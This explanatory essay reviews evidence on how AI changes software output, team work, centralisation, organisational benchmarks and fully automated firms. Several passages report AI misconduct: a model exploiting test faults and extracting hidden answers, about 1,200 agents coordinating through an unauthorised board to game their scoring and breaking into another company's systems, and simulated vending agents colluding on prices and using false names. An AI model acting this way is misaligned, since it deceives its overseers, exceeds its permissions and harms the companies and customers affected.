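People may adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked this by applying the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by about 23 per cent. AI agents that work while a developer watches raised commits by 109 per cent, so busy periods can't explain most of the gain.

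The drop from 17.3 to 1.3 looks larger than it should. AI tends to write long-winded code, so line counts mean little. The release figure also excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. Excluding them from the commit figure too would make it about 2.45, still far above 1.3. Some teams also publish on a fixed schedule, so AI might add more improvements to each of their releases without increasing the number of releases.

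Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one thing can stand in for another. It is zero for left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless, and very large for two brands of the same nail. In their model, if output at one stage rises by a factor A, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

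[θA^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which output at the next stage would rise after a 1 per cent rise at the stage before. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21 per cent, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. The calculation holds human effort fixed at the later stage. A real company could move people from writing code to reviewing it, so its limit should be higher, though it would still have one unless AI took over the later work too.

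Customers may be a further bottleneck. The researchers looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose in three of them and barely rose in the fourth, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. People also have limited time to spend on apps, which better programming doesn't increase.

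### A company that set out to double its output

Many of the developers on GitHub don't work together, so their commits show little about how a company adjusts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure.

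Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could measure how much each developer's output changed after starting, then subtract the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. If one developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those coworkers went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be about four of the six extra pull requests.

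By April 2026 the average had risen by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month. Much else had changed at the company by then, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI itself raised output by a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. The later gain is harder to interpret, because developers with more to do may use AI more. Two stricter methods put the average gain at about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. AI probably raised output, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

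The company was counting pull requests, but developers don't seem to have hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers accept that none of this proves the extra code was worth having.

The additional work soon reached the reviewers. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. In Garicano's terms, the developers were sending up far more questions, and the company had to reduce the work needed to answer each one. It did this largely by handing review to AI, which went from reviewing about 19 per cent of pull requests to about 84 per cent. People went from reviewing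 89 per cent to 68 per cent, and from commenting on 39 per cent to 21 per cent. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

Quality may not have suffered. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures only cover problems that appear within days or weeks. Code that works today but that nobody fully understands may be expensive to change in three years, and the study could not detect that.

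The company's experience is probably close to the best case, since it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound for that reason. The gain was about 44 per cent in collections of code started since 2022, but only 12 per cent, and not clearly different from zero, in older ones. A bank whose main systems are decades old would probably see a gain closer to the lower figure. Spending on the company's main AI tool rose about twentyfold in nine months, to $856 per developer per month, which is much less than a salary but still a significant expense.

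### One person with AI against a team of two

The number of pull requests measures how much people produce, but it is weak evidence of whether they still need each other. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment at Procter & Gamble, the household goods company. The researchers randomly assigned professionals to work on real problems in new product development alone or with one colleague, and with or without AI. The working paper covered 776 people, and the published version covers 791.

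In one experiment, people working alone with AI did as well as teams of two without it. Orrell's commentary on the experiment, *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI*, puts their gain in quality at 0.37 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it.

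Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about cause and effect than either of the software studies. It also bears directly on Coase, because if one person with AI can supply both kinds of expertise, a company has less reason to employ two people and get them to talk. But a pair working on a single problem is much simpler than an organisation. The experiment did not require anyone to remember a decision six months later, persuade a factory to change its machines, or discover that another department had already tried the idea.

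A simulation suggests that AI's benefits to teams could fade. *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes how Edward Anderson, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis modelled what a team's members, the team as a whole and its AI learn and forget over five years. With typical settings, AI raised the team's productivity 12.5-fold, but productivity began to fall after six months, and three years later it was only three times the starting level. In the model, AI helps people to specialise until they no longer know enough about each other's work to discuss it.

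Nobody has observed this in a real company, and the numbers depend on the settings the researchers chose. Most employers would still welcome a team three times as productive as before. The mechanism is plausible, though, and an experiment on people new to a task would not detect it. A loan officer who asks an AI model every question will also stop hearing what worries the risk committee.

### What companies report about themselves

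McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, surveys companies every year. In *The State of AI in 2025*, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and 39 per cent reported any effect of AI on operating profit. The respondents are managers, who may not know what caused a change in profit and may not want to admit that an expensive project achieved nothing. But McKinsey has little reason to play down AI's benefits, so the low figure for profit deserves some weight. It fits the bottleneck explanation, but it would also fit a delay in benefits, since the company that He and colleagues studied needed ten months to approach its target.

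Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a more extreme case because its core work, developing AI, is itself being automated with AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code going into its products and systems. That share was in the low single digits before the company launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic also reported that no AI system yet designs its own successor without human help.

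Anthropic produced these figures about itself, and they make a product it sells look useful. The change is too large to dismiss, but the GitHub figures showed that much more code does not necessarily mean much more finished work.

The amount of code also doesn't measure how quickly the company is making better models. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code was a quarter of the work of developing a model. If Claude did that quarter instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only about 1.33 times as fast (1/0.75). People at Anthropic presumably use AI for other parts of the work too, which would increase the speedup.

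### Does head office still need the person on the spot?

AI speeds up work, and it may also change who makes decisions. Hayek thought that many decisions should be left to the people on the spot because nobody could collect what they know in one place. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this case, using a model of who should own what.

A head office and its two café managers, for example, can't write a contract that covers everything that might happen, so whoever owns a café decides what to do when something unexpected comes up. Ownership also affects how hard people try. A manager who owns her café keeps some of the benefit of learning what the neighbourhood likes even if she falls out with head office, but she would keep none of it if head office owned the café.

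Let v be the value of a little more effort from a manager who works with head office and has only her own café's equipment. If head office owns both cafés and coordinates them, this value rises to λv. If she owns her café and works alone, it is αv, where α is between zero and one. The model divides the proceeds by averaging over every order in which the three parties could join the business. On average, a manager is without head office half of the time, has only head office as a partner one-sixth of the time, and has both partners one-third of the time. Her reward when everyone takes part is the same whoever owns the cafés, so central ownership gives her more reason to make an effort if

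λv/6 > v/6 + αv/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60 per cent. Central ownership never weakens head office's own incentives, so it is the better arrangement for everyone taken together whenever this condition holds.

Hayek's argument applies when only the manager can know what the neighbourhood likes. Head office can own the second café's ovens, but owning them adds nothing to its work with the first manager, because only the second manager knows how to use them profitably. The gain from coordination disappears, and local ownership is always better. AI restores the gain to the extent that it can turn local knowledge into data. A shopkeeper may once have known best which customers would want peppermint ice cream, but head office can now predict this from its sales records.

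The other change concerns how much head office can take in. Suppose there are N managers and head office can handle information about only K of them. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés, α at 0.2 and the capacity to follow 20 of them, coordination would have to make each manager's effort about six times as valuable. If AI let head office follow all 100, it would need to make it only about 1.2 times as valuable. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might win sooner.)

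Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs in retail of decisions moving to head office. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each branch when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. The cookie shops are a good example of the shift, but the market share is much weaker evidence, because a huge chain can still let its branch managers choose the stock. Bloom and colleagues, by contrast, find that some information technology gives local staff more autonomy.

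The disagreement is largely about whether AI will give head office the branch's knowledge or give the branch knowledge that only head office used to have. A loan officer with an AI model that has learned the bank's policies and past losses might need the risk committee less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can favour local decisions, but they expect head office to make the decisions where choices in different places strongly affect each other. That seems right for warehouse stock, but it is less clear for loans to bakers, because a loan to one baker hardly affects a loan to another.

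Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several conditions under which local decisions would survive. People may remain better at reading faces, handling objects and dealing with rare cases for which there is little data, though they expect this advantage to shrink. Even if AI made every decision, separate systems might still decide locally where messages take too long to arrive, as they do for a rover on Mars, or where nobody could foresee what instructions a distant system would need. Local judgement may also be worth more in turbulent times, when past data is a poor guide.

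Another reason for caution is that, in their own model, central ownership gives managers less incentive to learn anything. The branch officer talks to people in the town, which is how she knows that the bakery's landlord is selling up. An AI system at head office can only use such knowledge if someone collects it. If the bank recorded her conversations and let the system decide the loans, it would capture this fact, but she would have less reason to look for others, and people who knew that the bank was listening might tell her less.

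The last conditions depend on what people will accept. Competition law can stop companies from merging, privacy law can stop them from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a qualified person to make a decision. Customers may want a human to decide some things even when software would decide them better. European data-protection law already restricts making decisions as serious as refusing a loan without real human involvement, though it allows exceptions. A bank that moved all its lending decisions to a model at head office might therefore still need someone who could review the baker's case and change the decision.

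## Do comparisons with individual workers miss the organisation?

A bank that wanted AI to make its lending decisions would first ask how good AI is at the work. The usual evidence comes from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models. In most benchmarks that compare AI with people, the model gets one task, full instructions and all the material it needs, and the researchers compare its result with one person's score or working time. For the baker's loan, the model might get a complete set of accounts and the bank's policy, and have to decide whether the bakery qualifies.

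*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, describes classic reasoning benchmarks as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do in several hours. Epoch AI considers this kind of benchmark obsolete because the best models now do too well on it. It recommends giving up at least one of four features: text-only format, short tasks, easy grading, and experts' superiority over the models. The list does not include the assumption that the expert works alone.

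### Time horizons and GDPval

The best-known comparison with people is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed experts on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, in an expert's working time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, roughly along the curve

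P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time that the task takes an expert, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent should complete half of the tasks that take an expert 16 hours, and 80 per cent of those that take an expert four. The agent itself may need only a few minutes.

The 2025 paper put the horizon of leading models at around 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cheating has also made the results harder to interpret. METR (2026) detected GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that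 involved cheating.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

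A horizon also depends on whose time METR recorded, since an engineer who knew the code would finish sooner than an outsider. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would replace the hand-picked expert with everyone alive. They define a task's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that could do the task and B is a number that they estimate from test results. If B is 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do has level 2, and one that only one person in a thousand can do has level 3. This is a clearer meaning for "human level" than most benchmarks offer. But nobody can design and build an airliner alone, so for that task p is zero and L is infinite. The scale has no place for work that only organisations can do.

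OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, released in 2025, covers a much wider range of jobs than METR's software tasks. Professionals in 44 occupations turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Others in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half the tasks. OpenAI has since built a second version with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on this version. That figure doesn't measure how either model compares with a professional.

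The experts who wrote GDPval's tasks also chose the files for each one, so they had already decided what was relevant. At the bank, deciding what is relevant would include noticing that the application form has no box for the landlord's plans.

### What makes a simple task hard

In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) use the term "organisational task difficulty" for what such benchmarks leave out, which is the difficulty that comes from other people's information, authority and interests. They distinguish it from technical task difficulty, the difficulty of doing the work once somebody has supplied the objective, the information and the authority to act.

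In their main example, two companies have merged, and someone in human resources needs to find the service date for a group of employees, meaning the date from which their employment counts. The task itself may be trivial, but the answer could depend on the staff handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, the benefits administrator and some former employees. These sources may contradict each other, some of what they know may be confidential, and a deadline makes it important to choose whom to ask first. By contrast, an engineer with a complete specification may face a very hard problem but not need to ask anyone for information.

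Barres and colleagues divide the organisational conditions around a task into six dimensions. For each dimension, the table gives an example from the baker's loan and the number of prominent benchmarks, out of 522, whose designers claim to include it.

| Dimension | How it might affect the baker's loan | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | The analyst can't start until the branch officer has collected the accounts | 19 |
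| Information structure | Only the branch officer knows that the landlord is selling | 66 |
| Authority structure | The manager can sign for £100,000 but not for £2 million | 27 |
| Temporal structure | The committee meets on Thursday and the offer on the ovens ends on Wednesday | 34 |
| Incentive structure | The officer earns a bonus for each loan | 44 |
| Environmental dynamism | The treasury desk raises the rate while the analyst is working | 45 |

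In total, 118 benchmarks, or 23 per cent, claim to include at least one dimension, and some include several. That share has risen from 1 of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published in 2026. About 60 per cent of the papers mention at least one dimension, but only 16 per cent report a separate result for one.

Barres and Barton work at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help AI developers train and test their models. The other two authors, Nicolai Foss and Henrik Nielsen, are at Copenhagen Business School. If developers accept the paper's argument, they will need new and probably more expensive tests, which Mercor would be well placed to sell. This commercial interest is a reason to check how the researchers did their count.

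The researchers collected benchmarks from two public indices, from conference papers that had received an award or a prominent slot, and from the reports of five large AI developers. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the paper behind each benchmark along with definitions of the six dimensions. It had to supply a quotation for every positive label, and the researchers discarded any label whose quotation they could not find in the paper. When they repeated the labelling on 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94 per cent of the labels for what designers claim.

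This check is weaker than it sounds, because a model can make the same mistake twice. Only 235 of the 3,132 possible labels (six for each benchmark) were positive. If the 94 per cent includes cases where both runs answered no, two runs that assigned positive labels at random at that rate would agree about 86 per cent of the time. The researchers also worked from papers and didn't inspect the tasks, so they will have missed conditions that a designer built in but never described.

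On the other hand, their definitions are broad. A game opponent or a hacker counts towards the incentive dimension. Vending-Bench 2, in which an AI runs a vending-machine business with unreliable suppliers, counts under three of the dimensions, although the AI has no colleagues or managers. The gap looks much larger by a stricter standard. Barres and colleagues found only four prominent benchmarks, less than 1 per cent, in which the knowledge an agent needs is mainly in colleagues' heads. None of the 27 with an authority structure covers the common situation in which one person has the right to decide but someone else, who understands the matter, effectively makes the decision. Their main conclusion therefore probably holds, although the exact figure of 23 per cent is uncertain.

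Tests that are more organisational exist. The researchers looked at 523 conference papers that seemed to involve organisations or games, and 77 per cent of them claimed at least one dimension. Developers rarely quote these tests when they release a model.

### Agents among colleagues

The best-known test that gives an agent colleagues is *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which places the agent in a simulated software company with internal websites, shared files and a chat system. Language models play the other staff. In one task, the agent has to work out that a request for equipment exceeds the budget and persuade a colleague to ask for less. The best agent in the original study completed 30 per cent of the tasks.

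Newer models do better. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) ran 174 of the tasks with 17 simulated colleagues. When the models could write and run their own commands, Claude Opus 4.8 fully solved 50.6 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 47.7 per cent, and their successors may well score higher. When the researchers restricted the two models to 60 ready-made tools, the scores fell to about 24 and 25 per cent. The simulated colleagues were the same in both conditions, so about half of the agents' success depended on their software tools and not on how they dealt with people.

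Mak and colleagues also tested the two models on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and law that an agent does alone with a folder of files. Opus 4.8 fully solved 30 per cent of them. So adding colleagues doesn't necessarily make a test harder, and a low score doesn't show that an agent is bad at working in an organisation. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12 per cent on tasks in fields such as chip design and materials science, but the technical difficulty of those tasks could be enough to explain the low score.

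Simulated colleagues are also easier to work with than real ones. Before running their tests, Mak et al. fixed several faults in the simulated colleagues, including a tendency to miss messages. This was reasonable for comparing software tools, but real office workers often miss messages.

Scores vary widely between tests of this kind. *SlackBench* (2026) tests 33 models and agent systems on 140 tasks, with the history of research projects scattered across chat channels, documents and code. The best scored around 80 per cent, and most scored below 66. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which builds multi-week projects from thousands of messages, emails and transcripts. The top model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 per cent of the tasks.

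Much of the gap may come from the scoring. If a task has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 85 per cent chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 4 per cent of the time. How much a score of 3 per cent matters depends on what the employer does with the work. A manager can correct a draft that gets 17 of 20 points right if she can tell which three are wrong. The Decoder reports that stronger models tend to miss details that emerge only from combining several sources, and a busy manager would probably miss those too.

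The best evidence about organisational difficulty comes from an experiment that kept each task the same and changed only which files the AI agents could see. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records that a real one had donated. Two experts wrote eight tasks based on events at the real company and picked out the files that each task required, usually about nine. Three agents then did every task both with only those files and with access to everything the employee in that job could see, which for some jobs was 775 files.

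With the experts' selection, agents met 76.7 per cent of the grading criteria. With the full set of files they met 68.0 per cent. They also read the necessary evidence less often, for 72.8 per cent of the criteria compared with 90.4 per cent. When they did find it, they did about equally well in both conditions, passing 84.2 per cent of the time with the full set. They passed about a quarter of the time without it. If agents with the full set had found the evidence as often as the others did, they would have passed about

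0.904 × 84% + 0.096 × 25% ≈ 78%

of the criteria, which is slightly more than the agents with the experts' selection managed. So the trouble was in finding the right files and not in using them.

Eight tasks at one company is a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from 1 to nearly 16 percentage points. On one task the agents did worse with the experts' selection. Hua and Lian's result is also largely about searching, and Barres and colleagues' rules do not count documents that an agent can open by itself as organisational difficulty, however many there are. An agent looking into the service dates would also have to telephone the consultant, and nobody has measured as carefully how much needing to make such a call lowers a score.

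Other recent tests cover more of the six dimensions. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), the agent has to work out what needs doing from an employee's messages and files, without being given a list of tasks. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) divides a simulated company among eleven agents, three of which handle finance, legal and procurement approvals.

*Trilemma* (2026) gives each employee of a simulated company an agent that reads and posts messages under the employee's name, with a rule about what it may repeat from private conversations. The rule tests the agent's conduct rather than its ability. An agent could work out the correct service date by quoting a confidential message from the merger talks. It would get full marks on a benchmark that checks only the date, but the company might have to apologise to the people concerned or face a lawsuit. Barres and colleagues therefore separate an agent's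 ability to find its way around an organisation from its conduct there, and a more able agent will have more opportunities to misbehave.

### Errors in both directions

A high score on tasks done alone can overstate how useful AI is to an existing company, just as the extra code on GitHub made AI look more useful than the number of releases did. If collecting the facts about the service date takes three days and calculating the date takes ten minutes, an AI model that calculates it perfectly scores 100 per cent but saves the company only ten minutes.

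The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the same error affects forecasts. He cites data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, which he reads as showing far shorter horizons than METR's chart. He finds that the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, at an 80 per cent success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of that chart predict. He is reading the companies' figures from outside, and people may give harder jobs to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. But his explanation, that benchmark designers choose clear-cut tasks because they are easy to mark, fits METR's own finding about judgement.

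Comparing AI with one worker can also make it look weaker than it is, because a company with one capable AI agent can run thousands of copies of it, which it can't do with an employee, however skilled. In Mak and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.8 took about three minutes and cost about 37 cents per task. A thousand copies working for eight hours could attempt 160,000 such tasks for about $59,000, and at the same success rate they would complete about 81,000.

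Copies can also retry a task. If an agent succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 97 per cent of the time. The gain shrinks if the copies tend to fail at the same things or if nobody can tell which attempt worked.

A group of AI copies that communicate is fairly compared with an organisation, because the group can do things that a test of one agent would never reveal. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board to try to game their own scoring, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

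Such a comparison is possible in principle. A bank could send the same thousand loan applications to its lending department and to a team of agents, with the same budget and rules. It could then compare how long borrowers waited, how many good borrowers each side refused and how much money each side lost. Measuring the losses would take about five years, and the models would be long out of date by then. The lending department would presumably be using AI as well, so the bank would not be comparing people alone with machines.

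Researchers have taken some steps in this direction. *The Cybernetic Teammate* compared one person using AI with a team of two. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, a question about a whole company, but its capability testing consisted of five tasks. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That study compares an organisation with and without AI, which is much closer to what an employer would want to know. Such a comparison is hard to do convincingly because nobody can observe Anthropic in 2026 without AI.

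In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale for progress in AI, and that at the highest level AI can do the work of an organisation. The four levels below it are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a highly educated person, agents that act for people, and "innovators" that help with invention. The reported scale has no test for the highest level, and GDPval couldn't serve as one because it compares a model with one professional at a time. An AI system could beat the best loan officer, analyst and lawyer at their separate tasks without anyone having tested whether it could run a bank.

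### Will organisational difficulty last?

All of this may matter less as models improve. The best score on *TheAgentCompany* has risen from 30 to about 50 per cent, though the tools and simulated colleagues also changed. Speed alone may also solve some organisational problems. Agents in Hua and Lian's experiment failed mainly because they didn't open the right files, and a faster or cheaper model could read all 775.

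More radically, companies might remove the difficulty, so that AI never has to master it. People built today's organisations around their own limits. The bank keeps its knowledge in separate departments partly because no employee could absorb it all, and the file waits until Thursday because committee members have other work. A bank designed for AI could keep every record in one store that every agent can read, and decide on each loan the moment it arrives. An agent in such a bank might do well without learning to get an answer out of a reluctant colleague. Barres and colleagues accept part of this argument, acknowledging that organisation theory assumes limited attention, specialised knowledge and self-interest, and that these assumptions might not hold for a workforce of agents.

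They answer that capable agents with different roles, knowledge and powers would still form an organisation. Some agent would have to identify which others had the relevant facts and which could approve a decision. Faster work might even make coordination harder, because each agent's plans would go out of date sooner.

How much difficulty a company could remove probably depends on what causes the difficulty. The bank could eliminate the delays and scattered files that come from human limits, and rebuilding might cost less than teaching AI to cope with them. It has much less control over difficulty that comes from outside. Even a company with perfect records would inherit a rival's records if it bought that rival, and it would still need the former employees and the benefits administrator to answer the phone.

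Organisations also make some tasks harder on purpose. Barres and colleagues give the example of a nurse who can't administer a routine dose of medicine until a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it. The hospital adds these steps to an easy task because one person working alone sometimes makes a fatal mistake. A bank could avoid the wait for a manager's signature by letting the agent that recommends a loan also approve it, but then nobody would check the loan except the agent that had already decided it was a good idea.

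## Could a company run without human staff?

A fully automated firm is one in which AI does all the work, including management. To become one, the bank would have to replace the branch officer, the analyst and the manager, as well as the risk committee and whoever decided that the bank should lend to bakers. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that such a firm would differ from today's companies in much more than its wage bill. He thinks people who imagine a future with human-level AI focus too much on how clever each AI will be and overlook what large numbers of AI workers could do together because they are software.

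Patel is writing about future AI that can do almost anything a person can do, so the failures of current models don't refute him. He presents the essay as speculation and is 25 per cent sure that it is roughly right.

### From copied workers to copied firms

Patel's argument starts from the fact that AIs can be copied. An AI as skilled as a good loan officer might cost far more to train than a person, but a bank could spread that cost over thousands of copies with the same judgement and experience. It could therefore afford to teach them more than any person has time to learn. It could also copy a whole team whose members work well together. Patel extends this to managers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers.

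Patel imagines a central model that then absorbs what every copy has learned, so if one copy learned that a bakery's landlord was selling the property, the rest could soon have that information too. The firm could also use more computing power for more valuable decisions. For routine work it could use distillation, in which developers train a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce some of a larger model's abilities. The bank might distil a model that specialises in bakery loans and keep the expensive central model for setting policy.

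Patel takes the last step, evolution, from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best companies don't clone themselves and drive all the others out of business. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. The bank could give a new bank its manuals, but not its officers' sense of when accounts are doubtful or their knowledge of which colleague to ask. It can't even reliably keep these itself, because staff leave and habits change. A firm made of software could copy all of it, including how its agents work together.

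Copying matters because selection improves a population only if its successful members pass on what made them successful. Biologists summarise this in the breeder's equation,

R = h² × S

where S is how far the chosen parents stand above the average, h² is the share of that lead that their offspring keep, and R is the improvement in the average. Suppose that 100 lending firms differ in quality along a bell curve, and that copies of the best ten replace the other ninety. The best ten will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If human firms pass on a tenth of that lead to their imitators, each round of selection raises the average by 0.17 standard deviations. If software firms pass on nine-tenths, each round raises it by about 1.5, and a round might take weeks instead of decades.

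These figures are only an illustration, and they overstate the software firms' advantage. Some of the lead comes from luck or a good location, which even a perfect copy wouldn't inherit. A round of selection also can't be shorter than the time it takes to see which firms are doing well. An online shop may learn this in days, but a bank may need five years to find out which of its loans go bad, however quickly it can copy itself. And if every firm is an exact copy of the same parent, there are no differences to select among in the next round, so the firms would also have to keep trying new things.

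### What a copy would lack

The cost of computation limits the first step. Copying a model's file costs almost nothing, but each running copy needs processors. Patel suggests that an extra copy of a brilliant engineer would cost pennies, and also that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running its central AI. That is $500,000 for each of its 200,000 employees. Both claims could be true if routine copies were cheap and the central model were very expensive, but then the firm couldn't afford to use its best model everywhere at once. Companies wanting more AI workers would also bid against each other for chips.

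Another difficulty is that some of what makes a company successful is outside it. A copy of the bank would have the same policies and skilled agents, but not the borrowers who have trusted the original for twenty years, and it would have to compete with the original for the same bakers. Patel accepts part of this point. He expects data and intellectual property to protect companies from imitation, because a rival carmaker could clone Tesla's engineers but not the driving records that Tesla used to train its self-driving software. But a company can copy its own records, so a lack of data is more of a problem for its rivals, while customers' trust is harder for anyone to copy, including the company itself.

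Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes them poor at checking each other. If two agents each get a loan wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both get it wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each agent is wrong on 10 per cent of loans and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 loan in 100. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 loans in 100. If they always fail together, the second agent catches none of the first agent's errors. Human colleagues make correlated mistakes too, but a bank can at least hire people with different training. An automated firm could use different models for lending and checking, but it would lose some of the perfect understanding that Patel expects between copies.

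Even if AI workers understood each other perfectly, a company might still slow down as it grew. Wei, in *The automatic corporation?*, quotes the writer Vivek Haldar, who says that a company's output grows only as the number of employees to the power of ⅘, so doubling the staff would raise output by about 74 per cent. Haldar blames people's limited ability to process information and suspects that doubling the size of an automated company would more than double its output. Radner's clerks are a reason to doubt this, because they never make mistakes or misunderstand each other but still take longer to combine more figures.

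A firm with no outside suppliers would still need a way to know whether it was doing well. Companies plan with forecasts and internal targets, which can drift away from what customers will pay for. Branwen argues that profits and losses provide a slower but unbiased check on these. Patel agrees, and gives this as a reason the first fully automated firm might not take over the whole economy. The risk of drift grows as a firm does more for itself. For example, a bank that has copies do its analysis instead of buying it from outside no longer learns what others charge for that work.

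Patel also claims that copying would solve the principal–agent problem inside the firm, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your interests instead of their own. Copies of one model might well agree with each other, but that doesn't mean they would agree with the owner. Patel says in a footnote that he expects the problem to get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything about the business, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

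### Vending machines, simulated and real

Nobody has built a firm like Patel's, but Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI, has been giving agents small businesses to run. Some of these businesses are simulated. In Vending-Bench 2, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. The score is the average of five runs. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 over the year.

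In a more recent version, several models ran competing vending machines and could email each other under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models also tried to fix prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum it had proposed. These results show that agents can keep a business going through a long series of decisions. They are weaker evidence about real trade, because simulated customers buy according to a program and don't invent stories to get a discount.

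In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and secretly acted as its wholesaler.

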